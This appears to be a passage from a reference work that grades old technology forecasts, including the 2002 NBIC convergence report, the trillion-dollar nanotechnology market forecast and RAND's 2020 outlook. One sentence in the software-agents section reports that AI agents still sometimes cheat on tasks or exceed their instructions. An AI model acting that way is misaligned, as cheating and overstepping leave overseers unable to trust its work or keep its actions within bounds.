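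The contributors wrote on five themes: cognition and communication, health and physical capabilities, group and societal outcomes, national security, and the unification of science and education (Bainbridge, 2003). Nobody surveyed the contributors, and the list of predictions has no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how many of them believed each item. People who accept an invitation to write about improving human performance through technology are likely to be enthusiasts, so a broader group would probably have produced a more cautious list.

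The report was also less official than it looked. In a study for the European Commission, *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) write that people have often mistaken the NBIC initiative for a major official US programme. They conclude that the initiative's main function was to argue for more money for nanotechnology, whose promoters were also forecasting a trillion-dollar market. The US report's editors therefore had the same reason for optimism as the British experts who may have hoped their Delphi answers would attract funding.

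### The case for unity at the nanoscale

Bainbridge argued that the convergence of the four fields could greatly improve human performance over the next ten to twenty years, and that it would rest on "the material unity of nature at the nanoscale", which runs from 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Bainbridge and Roco (2006) explain the reasoning more fully in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*. Complex molecules and the building blocks of living cells form at this scale. The smallest parts of computer chips are this size, as are the sacs in which nerve cells store their chemical signals. Bainbridge and Roco argue that if engineers learn to control matter at this scale, tools and ideas from one field will work in the others, and all four will advance faster.

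The facts about size are correct, but they don't support the conclusion. A chip designer and a brain researcher may both study objects 50 nanometres wide and still have no useful method in common. Andler and colleagues found that very little of cognitive science dealt with the nanoscale. Cognitive scientists knew that the brain transmits information through molecules, but few found this relevant to their work. This was a serious problem for the thesis, because Andler and colleagues also regarded cognitive science as the key to achieving what the NBIC initiative promised.

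Experts surveyed more systematically were still optimistic about nanotechnology. In a survey of 139 experts from 30 countries for Nano2Life, an EU-funded programme, the median date for building human organs in the laboratory was 2018, according to the Foresight Institute's *Time estimates for nano developments 2008-2021*. Surgeons have implanted simple laboratory-grown organs such as bladders, but in late 2026 nobody could build a full-sized human heart or kidney for transplant.

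### The contributors' second thoughts

Bainbridge later asked 26 contributors to the NBIC reports when each of the twenty changes would be substantially achieved. He used the median, partly because a few people answered "never". The medians were 2015 for three items, 2020 for eight, 2025 for three, 2030 for five and 2050 for the one on space.

Within about four years of publication, the people closest to the project had therefore given nine of the twenty goals dates after 2022, when the original two decades ran out. Bainbridge did not expect the dates to be accurate and described them as a convenient way to record how far away each goal seemed.

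### The twenty claims

The verdicts below are this reference's own and cover the list as Bainbridge and Roco reprinted it. The deadline is the end of 2022, twenty years after publication. A claim counts as having come about if its main results were in ordinary use by then, without taking phrases such as "every person" literally. It counts as having come about partly or late if at least one predicted result was in ordinary use by late 2026. Laboratory demonstrations and small trials don't count, and neither does a new tool that didn't produce the predicted result.

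| Claim | Contributors' date | Verdict | Evidence by late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant access to needed information anywhere | 2015 | Came about | Smartphones and search engines were everyday tools long before 2022 | Most people had it, though about a third were offline in 2022 |
| New ways of organising make administrators vastly more effective | 2015 | Too vague | Remote work and shared documents are common | The claim gives no measure of effectiveness |
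| Wearable sensors and computers inform people about their health, surroundings and local services | 2015 | Partly | Watches track the heart, but few people wear a pollution sensor | Health data arrived, warnings of chemical hazards did not |
| People of all abilities learn faster and more reliably | 2020 | Too vague | Online lessons spread while school test scores fell in many rich countries | The answer depends on which kind of learning counts |
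| Teams cooperate across language, distance, culture and profession | 2020 | Came about | Video calls and machine translation are everyday tools | The claim required only that people be able to do it |
| Far stronger national security, with combat drones and invulnerable networks | 2020 | Partly | Drones are central to modern war, and hackers still break into government networks | Drones arrived, invulnerability did not |
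| Much greater creativity for artists and designers | 2020 | Partly | Image generators reached the public in 2022 | New tools came, but not the promised understanding of creativity |
| People understand the forces in their lives and make far better decisions | 2020 | Too vague | No agreed measure exists | Fair readers could disagree completely |
| Intelligent factories combine mass production with custom design | 2020 | Partly | Factories mass-produce custom dental aligners and hearing-aid shells | Most factories still make standard goods |
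| Cheap sensor networks greatly raise farm yields and reduce spoilage | 2020 | Partly | World cereal yields rose by about a third from 2002 to 2022 | Yields rose, but mainly for other reasons |
| Methods borrowed from other sciences revolutionise research | 2020 | Came about | Biologists analyse proteins and DNA with methods developed for language | The claim gave almost this example |
| Far more useful robots and software agents | 2025 | Late | Software agents do programming and office work; household robots remain limited | The agents became widely useful after 2022 |
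| A healthier, more durable body that resists ageing and is easier to repair | 2025 | Partly | Vaccines and heart surgery improved, but no treatment has been shown to slow human ageing | Repair became easier, ageing did not slow |
| Technology compensates for many disabilities and ends some | 2025 | Partly | Surgeons have fitted over a million cochlear implants | No major disability has disappeared |
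| Fast, direct links between brain and machine | 2030 | Did not come about | Small numbers of paralysed patients control computers | No promised use is ordinary |
| Machines and buildings made of materials with exactly the desired properties | 2030 | Partly | Carbon-fibre composites make up about half the weight of some airliners | Designed materials are common in aircraft but not in homes |
| Control of human, animal and crop genes, with an ethical consensus | 2030 | Partly | Modified crops are widespread, and regulators approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment in 2023 | The benefits came without the consensus |
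| Safe, cheap and fast transport | 2030 | Did not come about | Road crashes still kill over a million people a year | Better navigation and vehicles did not bring the promised result |
| A unified science curriculum transforms education | 2030 | Did not come about | Schools still teach separate subjects | The curriculum never spread |
| Bases in space and profitable use of the Moon, Mars or asteroids | 2050 | Did not come about | Reusable rockets have made launches cheaper | There is no base and no mining |
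| *Elsewhere in the report:* brain-to-brain communication | None | Did not come about | Laboratories have passed simple signals between volunteers | Nobody can send a thought |

Of the twenty listed claims, 15% came about in full and 65% at least partly. With half credit for the partial and late ones, the score is 40%. In the 2009 audit of Japan's 1992 survey, the corresponding figures were 10%, 68% and 39%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since different judges applied different rules to very different statements.

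The high number of partial verdicts comes largely from how Roco and Bainbridge worded the claims. The one on national security combines six developments, including smart materials and defences against nuclear attack. A claim with that many parts is almost certain to be only partly right, because some of the developments will arrive and others won't. Some parts of the claims were also safe forecasts, because American farmers had grown genetically modified crops commercially since 1996 and surgeons had fitted cochlear implants for decades.

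A more lenient judge could count the claims about wearables, creative tools and software agents as fully correct, and those about brain links, transport and space as partly correct. That would raise the share of fully correct claims to 30% and the share of at least partly correct claims to 80%. A stricter judge could count the claim about access to information as only partly correct, because so many people were offline, and call the claim about cooperation too vague. The same judge could fail the claims about factories, farming, materials and the body, arguing that yields and health would have improved anyway. The two shares would then fall to 5% and 40%.

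The health claims are especially hard to score. Life expectancy in the United States was about 77 years in both 2002 and 2022, but the pandemic lowered the 2022 figure, so the lack of a gain may not mean the forecast failed. Whether the claim about genes came true depends on what counts as consensus. Researchers around the world condemned a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, so there was wide agreement at the time against editing embryos for birth, but there is no such agreement about genetically modified crops.

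The contributors' dates were a good guide to which claims would fail. None of the eleven items they expected by 2020 failed, although three were too vague to test. Four of the nine later items failed, and all the full successes were in the earlier group. Like Japan's respondents, the contributors could distinguish near technologies from distant ones. They expected the four failed items by 2030 or 2050, so a reader who scored the survey instead of the 2002 list would have to wait until then to judge them.

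Bainbridge's survey covered another fifty applications, and some of the predicted dates were far too late. The contributors expected affordable sequencing of each person's genome in 2035, but the cost had fallen to around $1,000 by the mid-2010s. In the same item, they predicted a full understanding of how genes affect human performance, which nobody has yet. They also expected that by 2015 soldiers would have modified biochemistry that let them endure longer without sleep.

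No one seems to have scored the list claim by claim before. The closest work is a 2008 study by Andler and colleagues, who compared the state of research with the report's visions. The experts they consulted considered brain enhancement and physical enhancement the furthest from being realized. Their assessment was a useful warning six years into a twenty-year forecast, and they were right about brain links.

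### Direct links between brain and machine

Roco and Bainbridge claimed that fast, broadband links between brains and machines would transform factory work, control cars and ensure military superiority. The links would also lead to new sports, art forms and ways for people to interact.

The idea had a scientific basis. By 2000, researchers had used signals from electrodes in a monkey's brain to move a robot arm. In 2004 surgeons implanted about a hundred electrodes in a paralysed man, who learned to move a cursor by thinking about it. In 2023 two American teams reported turning brain signals into text at 62 and 78 words a minute for people who had lost the ability to speak clearly. The faster rate is about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink put a device with about a thousand electrodes into its first patient in January 2024, and he used it to play computer games.

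These results are remarkable for people who can't move or speak, but the 2002 claim was mainly about healthy people's work, warfare and recreation. A factory worker would need brain surgery to get a link that is slower than typing by hand. "Broadband" also overstates the capacity of a thousand electrodes in an organ with more than 80 billion nerve cells.

Another judge could reasonably call the claim partly fulfilled, since a paralysed man who talks to his family through an implant has gained a new way to interact. The interface itself would pass under Kott and Perconti's rule for weapons, which accepted experimental use. The verdict here is stricter because the claim was about what the links would change, and so far they have changed very few people's lives.

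*Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004), a European expert group's report, includes a short science-fiction story that is one of the best early explanations of why brain links might not spread. In the story, a company sells brain implants that give access to databases. The implants never work for 5% of users, another 5% lose access within three months, and half of the rest have to stop and concentrate to use them. A few users suffer brain damage. The implants fail commercially because another company had begun selling a wristband several years earlier that answers spoken requests and provides all the same services.

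Nordmann offered the story as an illustration, so it is not scored as a forecast. But voice-controlled watches were on sale by 2015, and implants that supply information to healthy people still don't exist. The story also shows that one technology can reduce the need for another, which the American list leaves out because it describes each technology by itself. Wearable computers and brain links are both on the list, and the computers would give people much of what they might want from a brain link.

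The European group made one forecast about brain interfaces. It thought a brain-controlled artificial hand, which a Swedish project was trying to build, was unlikely to become a mass product because control by brain signals is difficult and inefficient. It expected the hand to be a costly, customised aid for patients with no alternative, which describes brain interfaces in 2026 quite well.

The American contributors also had doubts. They rated the benefit of brain links at 6.4 out of 10, lower than all but two of the twenty items. They gave soldiers' control of weapons by thought a date of 2045 and a rating of 4.5, the lowest in the survey.

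Direct communication between brains is even harder. In 2013 a University of Washington researcher imagined moving his hand, and a computer detected the signal and triggered a magnetic pulse that made a colleague's finger move. This sent the equivalent of a single "go". *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), a critical article on the American project, pointed out that direct links between brains would require a much better understanding of how the brain forms thoughts. Without it, the receiver would have to read or hear the message like any other.

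### Useful software agents

Roco and Bainbridge also claimed that robots and software agents would become far more useful "because they will operate on principles compatible with human goals, awareness, and personality". The claim combines a forecast with an explanation, which need separate verdicts.

In 2002 the most familiar software helper was Microsoft's animated paper clip, which many users disliked. Voice assistants arrived on phones in 2011 and in homes soon after, but people mostly used them for small jobs such as setting timers and playing music. Had the deadline been mid-2022, the fair verdict on software would have been "partly". ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, a month before the twenty years ran out. It answered questions but did not yet act for its users. Agents that could do long tasks came later, and by 2026 people routinely gave them programming and office work that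 would take a skilled person hours.

Software agents therefore arrived a few years later than forecast. Under the 30% window that Mullins used, a twenty-year forecast can be off by six years, so they would count as on time. The contributors' median date of 2025 was almost exactly right. They gave the same year for a personal computer adviser that understands its user's emotions, and by then many people were asking chatbots for advice about their feelings. Whether chatbots understand emotions is debatable, but people were using them for the purpose the contributors described.

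The claim is less accurate for robots. They clean floors, move goods around warehouses and drive taxis in some cities, but in late 2026 few homes have a robot that can do general housework. A judge who gave the two halves of the claim equal weight might rate it partly fulfilled instead of late, but both ratings fall in the same category.

The explanation was better than it may have seemed in 2002. Language models became much more helpful when developers trained them on people's judgements of their answers, which is a way of fitting a program to human goals. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. But the models also depended on enormous amounts of text and computing power, which weren't part of the claim. AI agents still sometimes cheat on tasks or exceed their instructions,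 so they aren't fully compatible with human goals.

### Whether convergence caused the successes

Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, used "convergence" from the start to mean both rapid progress in several fields at the same time and growing connections between them. Only growing connections could prove the thesis right, because forecasts for computing and genetics could both come true if each field advanced quickly by itself.

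Two of the three full successes needed little beyond information technology. Phones, networks and search engines made information available almost anywhere, and video calls and translation software helped people work together. Software agents, the most impressive of the late arrivals, also came mainly from computing, although the idea of artificial neural networks came from studies of the brain.

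The third success is the forecast that scientists would borrow methods from other fields. Roco and Bainbridge gave the example of genetic research based on natural language processing. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, using a technique that other researchers had developed for machine translation. The forecast is one of the best in the report, but the exchange did not come from nanoscale engineering. A method for sentences could work for proteins because both are sequences.

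Nanotechnology contributed most clearly to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which enclose their genetic message in fat particles about 100 nanometres wide. These vaccines are the kind of combination the thesis predicted, and they probably saved a great many lives. But the claims that most depended on merging several fields, such as brain links and brain-to-brain communication, failed, so the successes are weak evidence for the thesis. This pattern doesn't prove that convergence has little effect, because computing may simply have been the easiest subject to forecast, as Albright's panel and the military study suggest.

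Progress in computing is weak evidence for the report's thesis, even though modern chips have nanoscale parts. Bainbridge and Roco defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include those chips, and described much of biotechnology as a variant of it, so almost any advance in electronics or medicine would confirm the thesis. Chip makers were also already shrinking transistors to this size for their own reasons, and would have continued without a theory about the unity of science.

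### Criticism at the time

*Carried Away with Convergence*, a 2003 editorial in the American technology and ethics journal *The New Atlantis*, compared the report's tone to a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000 and described its contents as "various and unrelated statements". It also said that the contributors mentioned ethical concerns only in passing and assumed too quickly that new technology would improve people's lives. It noted that early versions of the report had warned of "unpredictable catastrophe" if society failed to direct the change boldly, and that later versions left this passage out.

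This was mainly a criticism of the report's judgement, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't settle it. But in 2003 the editors also ridiculed particular predictions, and they were right about only some of them. They rightly doubted that people would soon run their minds on computers or gain a doctorate in mathematics "with one click". They also mocked "the Communicator", a system to overcome barriers of language, distance, disability and knowledge, but phones with live translation and automatic captions now do a good part of that.

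The 2006 article questioned whether the project was new. Computing had already sped up the sequencing of the human genome and made new forms of brain imaging possible, and a 2001 RAND study seemed to have anticipated the idea that the NBIC fields would reinforce one another. These examples suggest that the fields would have kept borrowing from each other without a special initiative. The article also pointed out that the report's contributors disagreed about what convergence meant. The overview traced everything back to the nanoscale, while the futurist James Canton used the word to mean almost the opposite of such reductionism.

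### The European alternative

The European Commission responded by setting up a group of 25 experts in December 2003, with Nordmann, a philosopher, as its rapporteur. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that help each other toward a common goal. With this definition, the group dropped the assumption that all the technologies meet at the nanoscale and made the goal a matter of choice. Its examples included treating obesity and processing natural language.

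The new definition also had a weakness, because it fits almost any project involving several disciplines. Nordmann reports one proposal for "converging technologies for salmon-productive aquatic environments", which combined genomics with economics and environmental science. That may be a good research programme, but a funder learns very little about it from the word "converging".

The group added the social sciences and humanities to the four American fields, to help develop the technologies and point out their limits. It suggested that thinking, meaning and social behaviour come from socialisation rather than physical facts, so engineers could not expect to solve every problem at the molecular level. It also preferred engineering "for" the mind and body to engineering "of" them, which in practice meant better tools and medical monitoring instead of implants that enhance healthy people.

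The group wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020, based on whether the public resisted new technology, whether policy protected cultural diversity and whether growth came before social and environmental justice. Research on health, education and infrastructure remained a priority in all four. Research on energy and the environment also mattered in each, but was more contested. This is useful advice for a research ministry, but it was also a very safe prediction, because Europe was very unlikely to lose interest in health.

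The European report makes too few forecasts for its accuracy to be compared with the American report's. Nordmann considered it too early to discuss likely impacts and left the credibility of predictions about 2020 to be judged later. The report's most confident statement, that converging technologies would shape daily life in Europe, is too vague to score.

The European group could be just as visionary, as its account of future health care shows. Patients would test themselves constantly with laboratories on a chip, a sympathetic "talking head" on a screen would treat simple depression, and hospitals would handle only injuries and some surgery. People do now discuss depression with chatbots, but hospitals still do far more than treat injuries and perform surgery. The group presented this as a possibility and immediately considered the drawbacks, such as the risk that constant monitoring would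 make anxious patients worse. The American list includes no such discussion of drawbacks, though one would have helped readers decide which claims to take seriously.

The group's approach prevailed in Europe. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project by Andler and colleagues, people came to see this approach as the official EU position, and most later government initiatives kept their distance from the American visions, especially on enhancing humans.

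### Whether a vision can be wrong

Defenders of the 2002 report can object that it never contained forecasts. Roco and Bainbridge wrote that many of their visions could become reality within twenty years if the country made the right decisions and investments, and Andler and colleagues also describe the contents as visions rather than genuine roadmaps. On this view, a missed date means only that the country did not make those decisions or investments.

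The wording gives the defence only partial support. The condition applies to the list as a whole, but the individual items say that things "will" happen. An official who read either of two news stories about the report would also have come away with a date. CNET reported in 2002 that the editors thought many advances were achievable in the next twenty years. *NSF report highlights potential of emerging technologies*, a United Press International story relayed by 2012Rocky, kept the condition that the sciences learn to cooperate, but still presented brain-to-brain communication within a couple of decades as a prediction.

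A conditional forecast can also be tested by checking whether its condition was met. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology research since 2001, so one of the four fields got generous support, but the national NBIC programme that the report called for never became a major official effort. Roco and Bainbridge did not say how much money each item needed or who should spend it, so their defenders can always argue that the investment was too small.

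If the defenders are right that the condition was not met, neither the failures nor the successes count as evidence of the report's accuracy. Smartphones, translation software and software agents all arrived without a national convergence programme, so the programme was evidently unnecessary for them. For brain links and space, where more money might have made a difference, Roco and Bainbridge could have made the claim testable by stating a budget and an intermediate result, such as a certain number of words per minute from a brain implant after ten years.

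## The forecast of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

A year before their report on converging technologies, Roco and Bainbridge forecast that nanotechnology would account for about $1 trillion of products a year by 2015, and that making them would take about two million workers. Roco later concluded that the world market had passed $1 trillion in 2013, while a count limited to nanoscale materials, tools and devices came to about $34 billion for 2015. The forecast's sector figures show that it counted whole products, so the larger figure is the fairer comparison. But the evidence for that figure comes largely from a survey that the NSF helped fund, and official statistics can't confirm it.

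### Where the trillion came from

At the White House in March 1999, Roco proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates US government research in the field. President Clinton announced it in January 2000, and that September the NSF held a workshop on how nanotechnology would affect society. The workshop report, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, appeared in March 2001 and gave these estimates for the largest sectors.

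| Sector | Annual value | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced materials | $340 billion | 10 |
| Semiconductors | $300 billion | 10–15 |
| Pharmaceuticals | $180 billion | 10–15 |
| Catalysts for chemical plants | $100 billion | 10–15 |
| Aerospace | $70 billion | 10 |
| **Total** | **$990 billion** | |

According to *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003), the estimate came from an analysis of companies' existing research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe. The catalyst figure was a trend extrapolation. It assumed that a business worth $30 billion in 1999 would keep growing by about 10% a year, which would bring it to $100 billion after twelve or thirteen years. The drug figure assumed that about half of all drug production would come to depend on nanotechnology.

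The semiconductor figure of $300 billion, almost a third of the trillion, was the safest because it required only that an existing industry carry out its plans. Chip makers sold about $204 billion of chips in 2000 and already planned to shrink their circuits below 100 nanometres, the usual upper limit for nanotechnology, around 2005. From 2000, sales had to grow by less than 3% a year to reach the forecast by 2015.

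Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, forecast a need for two million nanotechnology workers by dividing the trillion-dollar market by an assumed output of $500,000 per worker per year. He then divided the workers among regions according to where one company, Digital-Veeco, had sold its scanning probe microscopes. The United States had bought 40 to 45% of them, so he estimated that it would need 800,000 to 900,000 workers. By 2003 he had added 2.5 jobs in related fields for every nanotechnology worker, based on the ratio in information technology, which raised the total to seven million jobs.

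### What counts as nanotechnology

The best-known criticism of these numbers is Michael Berger's 2007 Nanowerk article, *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*. He objected that analysts were adding up the full price of anything with a nanoscale component. The consultancy Cientifica admitted that its total would include all of a $100 drug dose containing ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Another firm, Lux Research, used a method that would count every Chevrolet Impala because one part contained nanoparticles.

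The size of the market depends heavily on how it is defined. In 2004 Lux forecast $2.6 trillion of products containing emerging nanotechnology for 2014, 200 times its forecast of $13 billion for basic nanomaterials, as Assembly Magazine's *Nanotech Frontiers* reported. Including semiconductors nearly doubled Cientifica's forecast for 2015, from $1.5 trillion to $2.95 trillion.

BCC Research's *Nanotechnology*, a commercial market study, used a much narrower definition, covering only nanomaterials, tools for working at the nanoscale, and nanoscale devices. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021* gives the study's 2015 total as $34.3 billion. The table compares that total with the main later estimates.

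| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices, worldwide | $34 billion in 2015 | BCC Research | Sells market reports |
| US firms whose main business is nanotechnology research | $42 billion in 2017 | US Census Bureau | No obvious one |
| Selected nanotechnology companies, US | Nearly $1 trillion in total over two decades | Parnin Group | Worked for the NNI |
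| Products containing emerging nanotechnology, worldwide | Over $1 trillion in 2013 | Lux Research | Sells market reports; NSF and the NNI's office paid part of the cost |
| Products that need nanotechnology to compete, including chips, worldwide | $3 trillion in 2020 | Roco | Proposed the NNI and led it in its early years |

Berger was right that the headline misled people, but BCC's figure does not refute the forecast. Readers in 2001 could see from the sector estimates that the forecast included half of the drug industry's production and most of the chip industry's, but few read that far. Cientifica itself misquoted the forecast as 200 million workers, a hundred times too many. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony* (2011), a supporting document for a hearing, placed the NSF's forecast of up to a million American nanotechnology workers beside BCC's figure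 of $11.6 billion for world sales in 2009. At $500,000 in sales per worker, that would support about 23,000 workers worldwide.

Nanotechnology's contribution to a product would be better measured by how much less buyers would pay if the nanoscale part were missing than by the price of the part or the whole product. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 would not work without their fat particles, however little the particles cost, whereas an Impala would sell almost as well without its nanoparticles. But the difference in what buyers would pay is very hard to estimate for a whole economy.

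Roco's wording also became stricter over the years, although the forecast stayed at $1 trillion. In 2001 he wrote of products that nanotechnology would "affect", and in 2003 of products in which it would play a key role. By 2023 he was counting products that depended on nanotechnology to be feasible and competitive. The Impala counts under the 2001 wording but probably not under the 2023 wording.

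### The forecasters grade themselves

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced success in February 2014 in a press notice, *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014). The notice presented a Lux survey as an independent study, although the NSF and the NNI's coordination office had partly funded it. The figures, which the trade magazine Lab Manager reprinted, showed worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products growing from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. According to the notice, people had challenged the original estimate, and revenue had now reached it two years early.

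Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*, repeats that verdict and puts revenue at $1.19 trillion in 2013 and about $3 trillion in 2020. The figures are based on industry surveys and experts' estimates of what fraction of each industry's output depends on nanotechnology. Roco argues that this method is more reliable than adding up figures from individual factories, whose staff can't easily isolate nanotechnology's contribution. He may be right, but outsiders can't check an expert's estimate as they could check a company's accounts.

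The pace of growth is also suspicious. Roco's totals rise by about 53% a year from 2010 to 2013 and by about 14% a year after that. Sales may have surged before 2013, or the experts may have started counting more kinds of product. The semiconductor figures give some reason to suspect a change in coverage. Roco puts total semiconductor revenue at $150 billion in 2010 and $410 billion in 2020, but world sales in 2010 were about $298 billion. The 2010 figure appears to cover only American companies, while the 2020 figure appears to cover the whole world.

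Half of drug production was supposed to depend on nanotechnology within 10 to 15 years, but Roco puts the American share at about 15% in 2010 and 50% in 2020. By his estimates, the drug forecast probably came true several years late, even though the total market reached its forecast size early.

The workforce forecast has never been properly tested. Roco reports 2.38 million nanotechnology workers in 2013, but he calculated this by dividing revenue of $1.19 trillion by $500,000 per worker. With that method, the forecast of two million workers had to come true once revenue reached $1 trillion. The American share of the market fell short of the forecast. Roco (2012) recalled in a presentation that the forecasters had expected the United States to have $400 billion of the trillion, or 40%, but he later estimated its share at 28% in 2013 and 25% in 2020.

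### What official reviewers made of the numbers

Reviewers outside the NSF were more cautious. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review Congress had required, the National Research Council could not verify the basis of Lux's $2.6 trillion forecast. It also reported Lux's estimate that nanotechnology accounted for $158 billion of sales in 2004. Of that, 92% came from established processes, some of them decades old, such as making strong alloys and certain catalysts. Newer nanotechnology brought in less than $13 billion.

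In the target year, the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) told Congress that the usual data on revenue and market share did not exist for nanotechnology. Only eight months after the NSF's announcement, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had already urged the government to speed up commercialisation so that the nation could "reap the benefits" of its research, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2014). The NSF's announcement and PCAST's advice are compatible if most of the trillion came from chips and other established industries, and little from the new discoveries that the NNI had funded.

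The gap was even clearer in PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (August 2023), which called the programme a success and recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the law behind it because the field had matured. Senior figures from the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA led the review, so they were well placed to know how much of their industry works at the nanoscale. But they chose the Census Bureau's revenue figure of $42 billion for 2017, from about 3,700 companies with 171,000 workers. If American revenue grew steadily between Roco's figures for 2013 and 2020, it was about $500 billion in 2017, twelve times the Census Bureau's figure.

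The census figure is certainly too low for the whole field. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* points out that a company can register only one main activity, so a chip maker appears under semiconductors rather than nanotechnology. The same page compares the $42 billion in revenue with the $38 billion the government had spent on the NNI over twenty years. The comparison is weak evidence of whether the money was well spent, because revenue isn't profit and some of those companies would have existed anyway.

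The initiative then commissioned the Parnin Group to make a fuller estimate, which came to close to $1 trillion for the United States over two decades, according to eLCOSH's *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy!* (2024). Roco's figures imply about $3.6 trillion for 2014 to 2020 alone. Both estimates came from people who wanted to show the programme's value. The Parnin Group's is lower partly because it counted only selected companies.

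### The roadmap of four generations

Roco also forecast what the technology would be able to do. His roadmap had four overlapping generations of products, each beginning with its first commercial prototypes, according to Electronic Design's *Inside The Industry*. The dates below are those he gave the National Research Council for its 2006 review, and the verdicts are this reference's own.

| Generation | Date | Verdict | Evidence by late 2026 |
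|---|---|---|---|
| Passive structures, such as coatings | 2001 | Came about | Many are on sale, and tyre makers used nanoscale carbon long before 2001 |
| Active structures, such as transistors and targeted drugs | About 2005 | Came about | Chips with 90-nanometre features and a nanoparticle cancer drug were on sale by 2005 |
| Three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts | About 2010 | Late | In 2022 South Korea approved a vaccine made of designed proteins that assemble themselves |
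| Molecular systems, in which each molecule has its own structure and job | About 2015 | Did not come about | Molecular machines won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry but remain in the laboratory |

The first two generations had already appeared by 2006, so only the last two dates were forecasts, and both were wrong. On a lenient reading, the stacked memory chips of 2013 could count as three-dimensional systems, which would make that generation only three years late. The best candidate for the molecular generation is a type of DNA sequencer, on sale since about 2015, that threads the strand through a modified protein. But its main working parts are adapted from nature, whereas the roadmap described systems designed from individual molecules.

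Roco's 2023 review nevertheless places all four generations between 2000 and 2020. Its evidence of progress is a shift in the topics of research papers, with molecular systems coming into focus after 2015. Research papers are a much easier test to meet than commercial prototypes. The review also adds four more generations, including "emerging societal solutions", which are too vague to score.

Researchers made good progress towards some narrower technical goals. In 2000 the initiative set a 20-to-30-year goal of fitting the contents of the Library of Congress into a cubic centimetre of memory, which would mean storing each bit in 30 to 40 atoms. Roco (2019) noted that IBM stored a bit in 12 atoms in 2012. However, the device worked only near absolute zero and never became a product.

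The market forecast could succeed even if the later generations of nanotechnology failed, because chips, catalysts and composites could supply most of the revenue without molecular machines. The trillion-dollar figure was therefore not a sign that the more radical technology was on its way.

### Whether the funder's forecast was worse than others

An agency seeking money has a reason to forecast large benefits. Roco's 2003 article set out the trillion-dollar forecast and, a page later, a budget request of $849 million for the following year. Congress was then considering two bills to support the field. Annual federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to about $1.9 billion in 2010, though nothing shows how much the forecast contributed to the increase.

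Yet the NSF's forecast was more accurate than the main commercial one, from Lux Research, on the same broad measure, even though Lux was forecasting over a shorter period each time. Steady growth between Roco's figures for 2013 and 2020 would put world revenue at about $1.4 trillion in 2014 and $1.5 trillion in 2015. The NSF had said that it would exceed $1 trillion. Lux's 2004 forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014 was almost double the estimate for that year. Lux's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) still forecast $2.5 trillion for 2015, even after a 21% cut for the recession.

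BCC's forecast, by contrast, was too low. In 2010 it expected the narrow market to reach nearly $27 billion in 2015, according to Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *Global Nanotechnology Market to Reach $27 Billion in 2015* (2010). That was about a fifth below BCC's own later figure. Firms that sell market reports also profit from exciting numbers, so this comparison can't show how a disinterested forecaster would have done.

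The larger samples of Fye et al. and Mullins don't show that official forecasts are worse either, but they combined agencies that stood to gain money with statistical offices that did not. Someone could compare those of Mullins's 435 forecasts made by people seeking funds for the technology with the rest.

The NSF's own interest seems to have affected the checking of the nanotechnology forecast more than the forecast itself. The agency chose a broad definition, helped to pay for the survey that tested the forecast, and announced the result. Fixing the list of products in 2001 and having a statistical office do the counting would have been more convincing. The Census Bureau did not have a separate category for nanotechnology research until 2017, two years after the forecast fell due.

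## RAND and US intelligence outlooks for 2020 and 2025

The National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government, had less reason to favour any one technology than the National Science Foundation, which funded the technology whose market it forecast. The council published an outlook for 2020 in 2004, then a technology study and an outlook for 2025 in 2008. It also commissioned a technology report from RAND, which appeared in 2006. Of the sixteen applications that RAND ranked highest for 2020, six came about and seven partly came about. The council's six disruptive technologies for 2025 did worse. By the end of 2025, three had produced part of the expected change and three had produced very little.

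### How RAND and the council chose technologies

For *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006), Silberglitt, Antón and colleagues at RAND had specialists review scientific journals and write papers on biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials and information technology. The specialists looked for real progress in laboratories and signs of investment. The team used these papers to identify 56 applications, such as hybrid cars and drugs that attack only tumours.

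The team gave each application three ratings. Technical feasibility was the likelihood that it would be ready for commercial use by 2020. Implementation feasibility depended on market size and on whether the application raised serious policy disputes. The third rating, based partly on talks with regional experts, was whether the application would spread worldwide or only in some countries or markets.

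The team then ranked the applications by adding up points. An application earned one point for each area of society it could affect, out of twelve that included water, health and defence. It gained or lost up to two points for each kind of feasibility, and gained one more for global spread. Cheap solar power came joint first with 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The areas of society counted for so much that broad applications could outrank likely ones. Cheap self-sufficient housing made the top sixteen with 6 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 8, although the team thought it unlikely to be ready.

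RAND's ratings of how likely something is by 2020 are effectively forecasts, so it is fair to score them, even though RAND describes its results as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)".

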